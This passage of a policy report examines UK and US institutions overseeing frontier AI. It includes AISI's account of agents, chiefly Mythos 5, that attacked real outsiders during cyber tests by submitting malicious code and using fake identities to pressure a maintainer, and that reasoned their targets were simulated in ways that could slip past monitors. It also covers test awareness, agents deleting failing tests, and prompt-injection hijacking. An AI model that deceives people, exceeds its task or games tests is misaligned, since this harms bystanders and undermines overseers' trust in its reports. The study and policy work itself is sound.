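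Even a close match between the list and a funder's choices would be weak evidence that the Consensus influenced the funder. The planning committee used the priorities of AISI, NIST and the AI companies among its sources, so each could match the Consensus by continuing with its own plans. This could explain why debate appears both in the Consensus and in the research agenda of AISI's Alignment Project, which opened three months after the first conference. Better evidence would be a funder that cites the Consensus when it starts supporting a topic it had previously ignored.

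### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

The contributors do not think a shortage of research is the only problem, or necessarily the main one. In the executive summary, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". They are more cautious in the chapter on development, where they write that "some" incidents have "likely" been preventable through better prompting, training, adversarial testing and monitoring. They give no count in either place. An official who read only the summary would get the stronger claim, though it rests on the same evidence.

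In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. The paper discusses this incident as a reason to limit what agents can access, which requires no advance in the theory of debate. According to its conclusion, researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were not enough to make companies do it. The paper calls for stronger incentives and accountability but doesn't specify which laws or penalties would provide them.

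Known precautions cannot catch some failures, such as sabotage hidden in work that nobody can check, although a government with limited money might reasonably enforce them before paying for new oversight methods. For the failures that known precautions miss, the most practical request in the Consensus is that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues suggest measuring how many incidents of AI subversion occur inside companies and whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work.

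## From test findings to best practice in the United Kingdom

The revised Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, urged policymakers to set up incident reporting by frontier developers. By the end of that month, AI agents that AISI was testing had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. By December AISI had published an account of what went wrong, an investigation of the model mainly responsible, and a statement on the practices that frontier developers most urgently need. None of these documents is legally binding, and in November a parliamentary committee listed the legal powers that Britain lacks.

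### Agents that went after outsiders

AISI measures how well AI agents can hack by setting them challenges on a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. In July it compared two ranges by running seven models on them, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as evaluators commonly did, to find out the most the models could do.

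On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. They later found that agents had acted against real people or organisations 19 times, across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The five remaining models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

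In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent used deception while looking for a way to solve the challenge, although nobody had told it to.

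The incident was also a failure of oversight. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI learned of it from a general network alarm because it had no real-time monitor of the agents' work. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. It had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs with the necessary instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had not been clear to staff that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

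An ordinary code review stopped the attack. The maintainer had one suspicious change to read, which is much easier than approving 14,000 lines at once. AISI conceded that in several cases the attack had only narrowly failed.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it made three changes. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, monitors watch tests as they run, and designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task. By 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had applied a lesson about oversight within nine weeks without any rule requiring it to, but it was changing its own conduct and had nobody else to persuade.

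### Replaying the attack

Tighter controls would limit the damage next time, but they did not explain why Mythos 5 had attacked. During the test, it had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without a connection to the real internet to find out whether the model had any good reason to describe them this way.

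When an agent runs out of working memory, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. For the replay, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced words such as "persona" that wrongly suggested a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the exercise. Starting from each version, they let the model work for up to 50 more turns while another AI system simulated the internet's responses. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task. Each of ten models did 225 of the continued runs, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

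With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked when it resumed work, and it did so in every run even with all 16 clarifications. The investigators counted both preparing an attack and carrying one out. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

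Evidence that the target was real therefore changed what the model said but not what it did, while a direct order stopped it 88% of the time. The effect of the order is useful to anyone writing guidance, because telling an agent what it may not do takes little effort. On its own, though, an order would be a weak safeguard, since a company whose agents faced this situation 1,000 times a day would still see about 120 attacks daily. The order might work better in the agent's original instructions, where developers would normally put it, but the investigators did not test that.

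Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which showed more signs of suspecting an alignment test. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

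### Bad arguments that all point the same way

The investigators also collected the reasons the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They judged 15 kinds of reason clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used these more often than any other model they compared.

| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it proves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Human programmers who use these assistants have such files too |
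| The maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools | 83% | Many real programmers mention them |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that the attack was the intended solution |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | Nobody had authorised one |
| The date was 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning toward whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task acceptably. They based this on two findings. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. And every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack permissible.

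Some of this may have a less sinister explanation, which is that a model trained mostly on artificial exercises may treat everything it meets as one, whether or not that helps it. But a fixed tendency would not grow stronger without new evidence, and Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer it worked on the task. The investigators suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because only the developers know the details of the training.

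The investigation relied on AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and the Singapore Consensus had just named the trustworthiness of AI overseers as a core research gap. Anthropic's Opus 5 classified every result, although it was also one of the models under investigation, and it ran the simulated environment in the wider set of tests. Much of the evidence consists of what the models wrote about themselves, which nobody can fully verify. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that they could not have analysed the incident without the written reasoning.

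For anyone who monitors agents, the invalid reasons are more worrying than an open admission would be. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any mention by the model of harm to real people, so a monitor that searched only for such mentions would have found nothing in at least 43% of each model's attacks. A monitor could also examine the actions, but a plausible excuse may still mislead it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in a separate incident at the company, because the model's reasoning had explained the behaviour away.

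### The advice to evaluators

To see whether July's events were isolated, the investigators built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has a legitimate security challenge to solve but could also attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 8% and 7%, and four other models scored 1% or less.

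A low score could have several causes. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might be more likely to attack where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of memory before the test ended. Newer Anthropic models usually gave a better reason for stopping, which was that the attack was harmful or outside the task. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise the exercise as a test of alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values rather than from recognising the test.

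Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that its tools were returning invented results. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated, although a developer might reasonably dismiss an attack by a model that had recognised that no one could be hurt.

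Their main reason is that models also write this when it is false. Mythos 5 did so in July while attacking a real person. OpenAI detected similar statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where staff were using the model for real work. If evaluators discounted every failure that came with such a statement, they would discount failures like the one in July.

The advice is specific enough to follow, and it changes how an evaluator should score a result. It could also matter for safety cases, because a developer who claims that a model is harmless since it misbehaves only in simulations would have to show that the model can tell a simulation from the real world. But it is a recommendation in a research paper, so evaluators can keep their old scoring. When AISI (2026) published the investigation on 23 October, it added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model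 behaves as expected.

### Best practice without a mandate

By then AISI had also turned from its own conduct to that of developers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which AISI published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices and controls it thinks the industry most urgently needs. AISI argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially now that risks appear while companies are still developing a model. The July incident is an example, since it involved models in a test laboratory with their filters off. AISI drew on three years of its own testing and research, and on work with companies and other technical authorities, including the US centre.

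Calling a practice urgently needed goes further than the Singapore Consensus, which listed research priorities, and comes close to saying that developers should already be doing it. But AISI also wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort, and hopes that the resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards. The statement is therefore guidance that may lead to a voluntary standard.

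The political push came from Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who committed Britain at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Narayan announced AISI's statement in his speech on 12 October and called it an initial view of where the government wants to see progress. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them.

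The comparison with the factory inspectors of 1833 supports stronger powers than AISI has. The inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission and penalise him for what they found. AISI has at least 25 times as many experts, but they cannot enter an AI company without its permission or penalise it for what they find.

Guidance can take effect without a statute if buyers insist on it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI systems in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. An electricity network could then refuse to buy a coding agent that no certified firm had tested. The proposal would widen AISI's remit, so they think ministers would have to decide on it deliberately.

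Several other national institutes and independent evaluators voluntarily use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models. But Inspect saves its users work, while a developer asked to pause training until a monitor has checked each run would lose time to its competitors. The spread of Inspect is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept more burdensome practices.

If developers improve their monitoring, it will be hard to show that AISI's statement was the reason. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents of their own in which agents took unauthorised actions, and any of them might have tightened controls for that reason.

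### Testing by consent

The investigation of Mythos 5 depended on access that only a developer can grant. AISI had the full written reasoning of every model it analysed and could run the models without their cyber filters. It also agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic cooperated even though one of its own models ranked worst in the findings.

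Early access is especially important for research on oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, which the institute learned by testing models before their release. An institute that had to wait for the public version would learn of such a change only after customers had begun to rely on the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well, so there is no established test that a company could run on AISI's behalf.

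Companies can withdraw their consent. In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, Politico reported on the 24th. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

A seventeen-day delay could use up most of the time AISI has to test a model. If a developer gave outside testers three weeks before launch, AISI would have four days left, enough to run standard tests but probably not to follow up anything odd. The developer would not have refused AISI anything, and the public would have no way of knowing that the testing had been less thorough than usual.

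The dispute also exposed a weakness in the case for new British powers. A statute could require a company to share a model with AISI before selling it in Britain. If Washington asked the company to wait before sharing it, the company could not satisfy both governments. Most leading Western developers are American, and a company in this position might launch late in Britain. A legal duty would at least force it to choose openly, whereas under the voluntary arrangement it could comply with the American request without legal consequences.

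Even full access to a model before release leaves out much of what matters for oversight. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, while many risks depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally. A tester with access only to the model cannot find out whether anyone at the company reads monitoring alerts. GovAI proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to staff and documents. The assessments would run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter, and would cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the alignment of models. Chief executives of frontier companies had recently committed to hosting such assessments, but evaluators would still need an invitation from the company.

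### Ten gaps in British law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered the question of powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. It praised AISI's work and wanted the voluntary cooperation behind that work protected and strengthened. But it found ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The examples on the right of the table illustrate what filling each gap could mean for the supervision of AI systems, and do not come from the committee.

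| Gap | What filling it could mean for oversight |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | A stated limit on how many faults an AI reviewer may miss |
| Statutory powers for model access | Tests of a model whose developer would rather wait |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Outsiders measure the error rate of a company's monitor |
| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Duties that begin before a model has any customers |
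| Safety evidence before release | A safety case as a condition of launch |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Disclosure of cases like July's, whoever ran the test |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | An order to withdraw an agent that evades its monitor |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Extra checks before a company publishes a model's weights |
| Liability and redress | A route to compensation for someone an agent attacks |
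| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can safely reveal that nobody reads the alerts |

Nearly all of these gaps concern powers and duties, which more research would not supply. The exception is the missing definitions, because whoever sets a threshold for a method must first know what the method can achieve. If a law required AI reviewers to catch 99% of serious faults, nobody could say whether debate or any other method would meet that threshold on real code. There is also continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026).

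The committee thought no single approach would be enough. It suggested that Britain may need targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm could bring oversight research into law without naming a method. A developer accused of breaching the duty would want to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, and a court might naturally look to AISI's list of urgent practices to judge this, even though AISI never meant to mandate them.

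British law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledged, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The committee was particularly concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and no authority can recall. AISI can test these models without anyone's consent after their release, but its findings then come too late to prevent it.

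Ministers had promised legislation well before the committee asked for it. In January 2025 the government agreed with an earlier Commons committee that Britain needed laws specific to AI. It said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Twenty-two months later Britain still had no such rules. Narayan's promise in October to legislate "wherever necessary" was vaguer than the government's 2025 promise.

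### A trusted adviser or a regulator

Supporters of the present voluntary arrangement can argue that developers have less reason to hide embarrassing transcripts from AISI because it cannot fine them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a steady exchange in which test findings strengthen safeguards and inform companies' decisions about deployment. If a company privately fixes a fault after a call from AISI, the public benefits even if no expectation is ever written down. Australia has copied the voluntary model, according to *Reports*, an August 2026 ITPro article on possible British regulation.

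Critics reply that companies' goodwill is least reliable when testing matters most, because a company with a worrying model and a competitor about to launch has a reason to delay. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, calls voluntary commitments a start but argues that real safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight. The American request in September strengthens this argument, because even a willing company may have to consider a more powerful government's wishes.

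Voluntary cooperation may still create an expectation, though it cannot impose a consequence on a company that refuses. Ministers could announce that they expect every developer selling to the public sector to follow AISI's practices, and companies would probably take notice even without an Act of Parliament. Existing regulators also have their own powers. ITPro reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after recent cybersecurity incidents.

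Those who want legal powers disagree about who should hold them. The campaign group ControlAI would turn AISI into an independent regulator that sets and enforces safety standards for frontier models, which would give enforcement to the body that already has the technical knowledge. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says instead that a new regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed, and describes a debate about whether to create it soon or to give ministers interim powers first. Under that plan, AISI could continue as a technical adviser. Keeping the scientists and the enforcers apart also fits better with the committee's view that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts.

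The July incident supports keeping regulation separate from AISI. AISI chose the settings that let agents reach real people, so a regulator inside AISI would have had to judge its own colleagues. AISI instead arranged to share transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, for review. If AISI had the power to penalise other organisations for similar mistakes, it might also have found it harder to be as frank about its own.

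A body can have the power to obtain evidence without the power to punish. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, for example, can demand evidence after a crash, but it does not apportion blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority sets and enforces the rules. A law could similarly entitle AISI to see a model and its reasoning while leaving penalties to another body. Companies might still become more guarded, since AISI's findings could reach a regulator. Pilots and airlines have the same worry, and aviation deals with it partly by restricting how others may use what investigators collect.

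For now, the AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on ministers for its influence. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham the institute's letter of 29 November, but only ministers and Parliament can turn AISI's advice into a duty on developers.

British governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so a response to this one would be due by 18 January 2027. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

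## How the US centre and the international network write guidance

The US centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But it is part of NIST, which has worked on measurement and standards since 1901. Federal agencies often write NIST documents into contracts, so the centre's guidelines could affect more developers than one would expect from its budget.

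### Three names in three years

In NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the US AI Safety Institute described its job as publishing "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms" for advanced AI. That description was broad enough to include ways of supervising a model, such as debate or automatic monitoring.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the office a different mandate when he renamed it CAISI in June 2025. A week earlier, he said at an awards ceremony that the government would test models but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and tracks the spread of foreign AI.

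One of the US centre's tasks is technically close to oversight research. NIST asks it to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. A hidden fault is just as hard to find in an American model as in a Chinese one, so a method that worked on one should help with the other.

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives 29 September 2026 as the date of the order that led to the centre's third name. NIST last updated its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day, but its page about the centre gives no date for the new name.

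*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order uses "super intelligence" to mean whatever American law already defines as artificial intelligence. The word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella explains. The term alone therefore does not show that the centre studies how people could supervise such an intellect, which is the hardest problem in scalable oversight. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the term "artificial intelligence". The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress.

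### Where the centre's priorities mention alignment

On 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) gave its outside advisory committee a briefing that listed five focus areas for the centre:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

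None of these is about alignment or oversight. The briefing uses the word "alignment" only to describe agreement with the administration's AI Action Plan and how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points.

### How NIST makes a guideline

NIST often starts with a request for information, which asks anyone interested to answer a list of questions. Its staff then write a draft, publish it for comment, and revise it, sometimes through a second draft, before issuing a final text. Researchers can submit their findings at several points without an invitation.

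NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It asked, among other things, which important practices were missing and when such tests were less useful than other kinds. On the last day, Princeton University researchers submitted *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presented their recent findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST does not plan to publish the comments it receives, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whose research changed the text unless commenters release their own, as the Princeton group did.

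A NIST guideline can also help produce a formal standard. Under a pilot that NIST announced in March 2025, its staff write an outline, take comments, and turn it into a "zero draft" for standards organisations to develop further. The first two topics are AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets.

The AI 800 series has four documents so far.

| Document | What it covers | Use for supervising AI systems |
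|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, second draft, 2025 | How developers can manage the risk that people misuse their models | Little: the danger comes from the user |
| AI 800-2, first draft, 2026 | How to choose, run and report automated tests | Indirect: better tests of what a model can do |
| AI 800-3 | How to calculate the uncertainty in a test score | Indirect: the same statistics apply to an AI reviewer's error rate |
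| AI 800-4 | Current practice and difficulties in monitoring AI after deployment | Closest to oversight, but a survey of the field |

NIST does not mention debate or weak-to-strong generalisation in its descriptions of the four documents. The descriptions also show that the series draws on different research from that used in AISI's debate sketch. NIST attributes the practices in AI 800-2 to its work testing frontier models with American companies and to research on measurement. It says AI 800-4 organises findings from workshops with practitioners and a literature review. For AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 models on three well-known benchmarks and found that its statistical method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

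A regulator would need to work through the statistics before setting a threshold for AI reviewers, whichever oversight method a company used. Suppose a company plants 20 faults in its refund code and its AI reviewer finds 19. The company could advertise a 95% success rate, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. To show with 95% confidence that the reviewer catches at least 99% of such faults, the company would have to plant about 300, and the reviewer would have to find them all.

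AI 800-1 is the oldest of the four, and its status is unclear. Comments on its second draft closed in March 2025, under the old institute. The briefing a year later listed the other three documents but not AI 800-1.

### Agents that outsiders can hijack

NIST's research on AI agents began mainly with hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a customer's complaint might include an instruction in white text for the shop's agent to send refunds to another account. In experiments it described in January 2025, the centre built an imitation of Google's office software, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether planted instructions could take over an agent working there.

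The centre has since automated its attacks. Its system, modelled on evolution, tries many attacks, keeps the most successful and varies them. The amount of searching it needs measures how secure the model is. NIST reported that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Andrea Lincoln had made a similar point about supervision methods when she argued for proofs.

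This work focuses on outsiders attacking an agent, whereas oversight researchers also worry about the agent's own aims. In practice the two problems overlap. A hijacked agent that refunds the wrong customer may leave much the same record as one that does so without outside instructions, and a monitor could catch both. In its request for information on agent security, which drew about 400 submissions, NIST asked for ways to limit and monitor deployed agents' access. This is the closest the centre has publicly come to asking about AI control, but the request does not recommend it. In March 2026 NIST listed guidelines on agent security as forthcoming.

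### Testing agreements without published results

The centre tests American companies' models under agreements with them. The original institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

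Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. According to NIST's March briefing, the centre's agreements can also include privileged access before and after release, and can waive the company's terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers from trying to break the model's safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and other agencies take part through a taskforce that CAISI leads.

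The centre shares its results with developers in confidence, to help them improve their safeguards. Like AISI's private calls to companies, this sets no public expectation for other developers. Tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers would also provide little evidence of whether anyone at the company can supervise the model. The agreements allow other research, so they could cover oversight if both sides wanted.

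By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported, and Congress had begun to ask why that August. The head of NIST was running the centre temporarily, after one director lost the job within days in April and his successor resigned after a few months. Partners can still publish, and in October Scale AI released a test of models' risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the company's first benchmark from a partnership with the centre.

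President Trump has meanwhile given the most important decision about frontier models to another agency, the NSA. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only consulted on the design of the process. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, but the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

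Outside researchers cannot criticise a classified threshold or find out which studies it relies on. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the voluntary testing framework was also unpublished on 10 September, a month after officials finalised it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners. Her plan would restore a public role for NIST but leave the final decision to the security agencies.

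### How a purchaser can make guidance matter

A buyer can make NIST guidance binding by writing it into a contract. In cybersecurity, the Pentagon does this by requiring defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's SP 800-171. A state legislature could likewise refer to a NIST document in a law.

In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. GSA runs USAi, a platform through which federal employees use AI models. GSA said that CAISI provides tools and advice for choosing benchmarks and testing models on real government work. The two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists that others can use to assess AI products.

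An agency buying a coding agent for its benefits system could write into the contract that the supplier must follow AI 800-2 when reporting test results and keep the full records. A supplier that refused could still sell elsewhere, but it would lose the sale. Once a company had built the necessary procedures, it might find it simplest to use them for all its customers.

GSA has not said that it will make this a condition of purchase, and the partnership's stated aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. A checklist based on existing guidance would also have the same gaps as that guidance. The agency could use it to learn how well the agent writes code, but probably not how often the supplier's reviewers notice errors in that code. An official could still ask for that figure, but without an agreed test, each supplier would choose which faults to plant, and most would presumably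 choose ones that their reviewers could find.

### What the ten members of the Network agreed

In December 2025, the Network dropped "safety" from its name, and CAISI hosted Network members, companies and technical organisations in San Diego alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The discussions led to a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which the Network published on 13 February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. NIST also described CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

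Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expanded this work in July in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* is for independent organisations that test AI models, and is based largely on the draft of AI 800-2. In an automated evaluation, a program grades the answers, and that program is often another language model.

| Subject | What members advise | What they left open |
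|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Tune prompts on one set of questions and keep another for the final score | Whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice |
| Grading by AI | Compare the AI judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample | None stated |
| Records | Keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge | Which steps to put first when money is short |
| Refusals | Look through the logs for tasks the model declined | No robust way to prevent unintended refusals |
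| Awareness of tests | Report it when a model writes that it is being tested | How to measure awareness that a model does not express |

Some of the advice is precise. For a benchmark of 500 questions, an evaluator might use 5 to explore, 370 to adjust the prompts and the remaining 125 for the score it reports. If it didn't hold those questions back, the prompts could be tuned to the questions being scored, and the score could overstate the model's performance.

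The document concentrates on capability, or what a model can do. Members left out tests of safeguards, of agents, and of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, though they may cover these later. This excludes much of what oversight researchers want to know. An evaluator who follows the advice could establish that a model can hide a fault in a program, but the advice doesn't cover testing how likely the model is to do so. AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 attack tested propensity, since it examined whether a model would do something harmful.

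Members also left out how to interpret results, which probably made agreement easier. The European Union regulates AI developers, while CAISI's mandate includes guarding American technology against foreign regulation it considers burdensome. They can agree on how to calculate a score without having to say what score is good enough. The advice could still support a regulatory expectation because, as the members point out in a footnote, the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

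### From a paper on logs to international advice

Judging by their titles, none of the 27 works in the bibliography is about debate or weak-to-strong generalisation. The document instead covers oversight as a way to check that test results are genuine.

Members advise evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed runs and strange outputs, because an average score can hide what happened. If a coding agent deletes the test it keeps failing, the score goes up and only the transcript shows why. For more detail, they refer readers to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), a joint paper by researchers at AISI, CAISI and elsewhere. The paper came out in April and reached international guidance three months later. The debate sketch took nine months to reach the International AI Safety Report, which left out most of its content.

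The paper on logs had several advantages over the debate sketch. Two members of the Network helped to write it, and it dealt with a problem that evaluators already have. Following its advice also takes them little effort. The paper may not be the original source of that advice, since the bibliography includes an article on reading agents' transcripts that CAISI published in 2025. Both the paper and the guidance probably recorded what the two institutes were already doing.

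When there are too many transcripts to read, members suggest using language models to scan them for cheating or for signs that a model has detected the test. They define transcripts to include the model's written reasoning, so the Network recommends something very like chain-of-thought monitoring, but for evaluators checking a test rather than developers supervising an agent at work.

The safeguard for every AI judge or scanner is a person who checks a sample of its decisions. This works for the engineer with 14,000 lines of refund code, because she can understand any function she has time to read. It works less well for rare faults. If one function in 100 has a serious fault, a sample of 200 will contain about two, which is too few to show how well the AI reviewer finds them. The guidance does not address proofs that no human can follow, where sampling would not help because people could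 not mark the sample correctly.

The document also shows that such advice has little force, even over the bodies behind it. Members recommend disabling internet access unless a test needs it, so that models can't look up answers. But in the month the document appeared, AISI, which coordinates the Network, was still granting internet access by default in the cyber tests where agents attacked outsiders. Agent tests were formally out of scope, although members wrote that many of the practices apply to them too.

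### Two readings of the turn to measurement

Supporters of the change can argue that it kept the work going. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote in 2025 that CAISI continued the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. Since then the number of frontier developers with testing agreements has grown from two to five, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Measurement is also useful to governments that disagree about regulation, and no oversight method can get official backing until somebody has measured how often it fails.

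Carvao saw the renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The March focus areas support his view. Critics can also cite a warning from the Network's members that automating a test pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Institutes that define their job as measurement may face the same pressure, and whether a model is honest about work that nobody can check is among the hardest things in the field to score.

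The record since 2025 only partly supports the claim of political durability. The centre has changed its name twice, but it has not had a stable leader or kept its research public, and the NSA received the power to decide which models need special handling. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this closeness could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear it could lead the centre to soften its findings.

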